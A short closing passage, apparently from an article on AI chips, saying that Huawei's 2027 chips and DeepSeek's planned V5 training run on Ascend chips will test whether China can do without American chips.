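The next year should be more informative than the last four. If Epoch AI is right about the stockpiles, Huawei will have to make its 2027 chips almost entirely with Chinese or smuggled memory. DeepSeek is due to try training V5 on those chips. A competitive V5, trained mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips and released on time, would be the best evidence yet that China can do without American chips.
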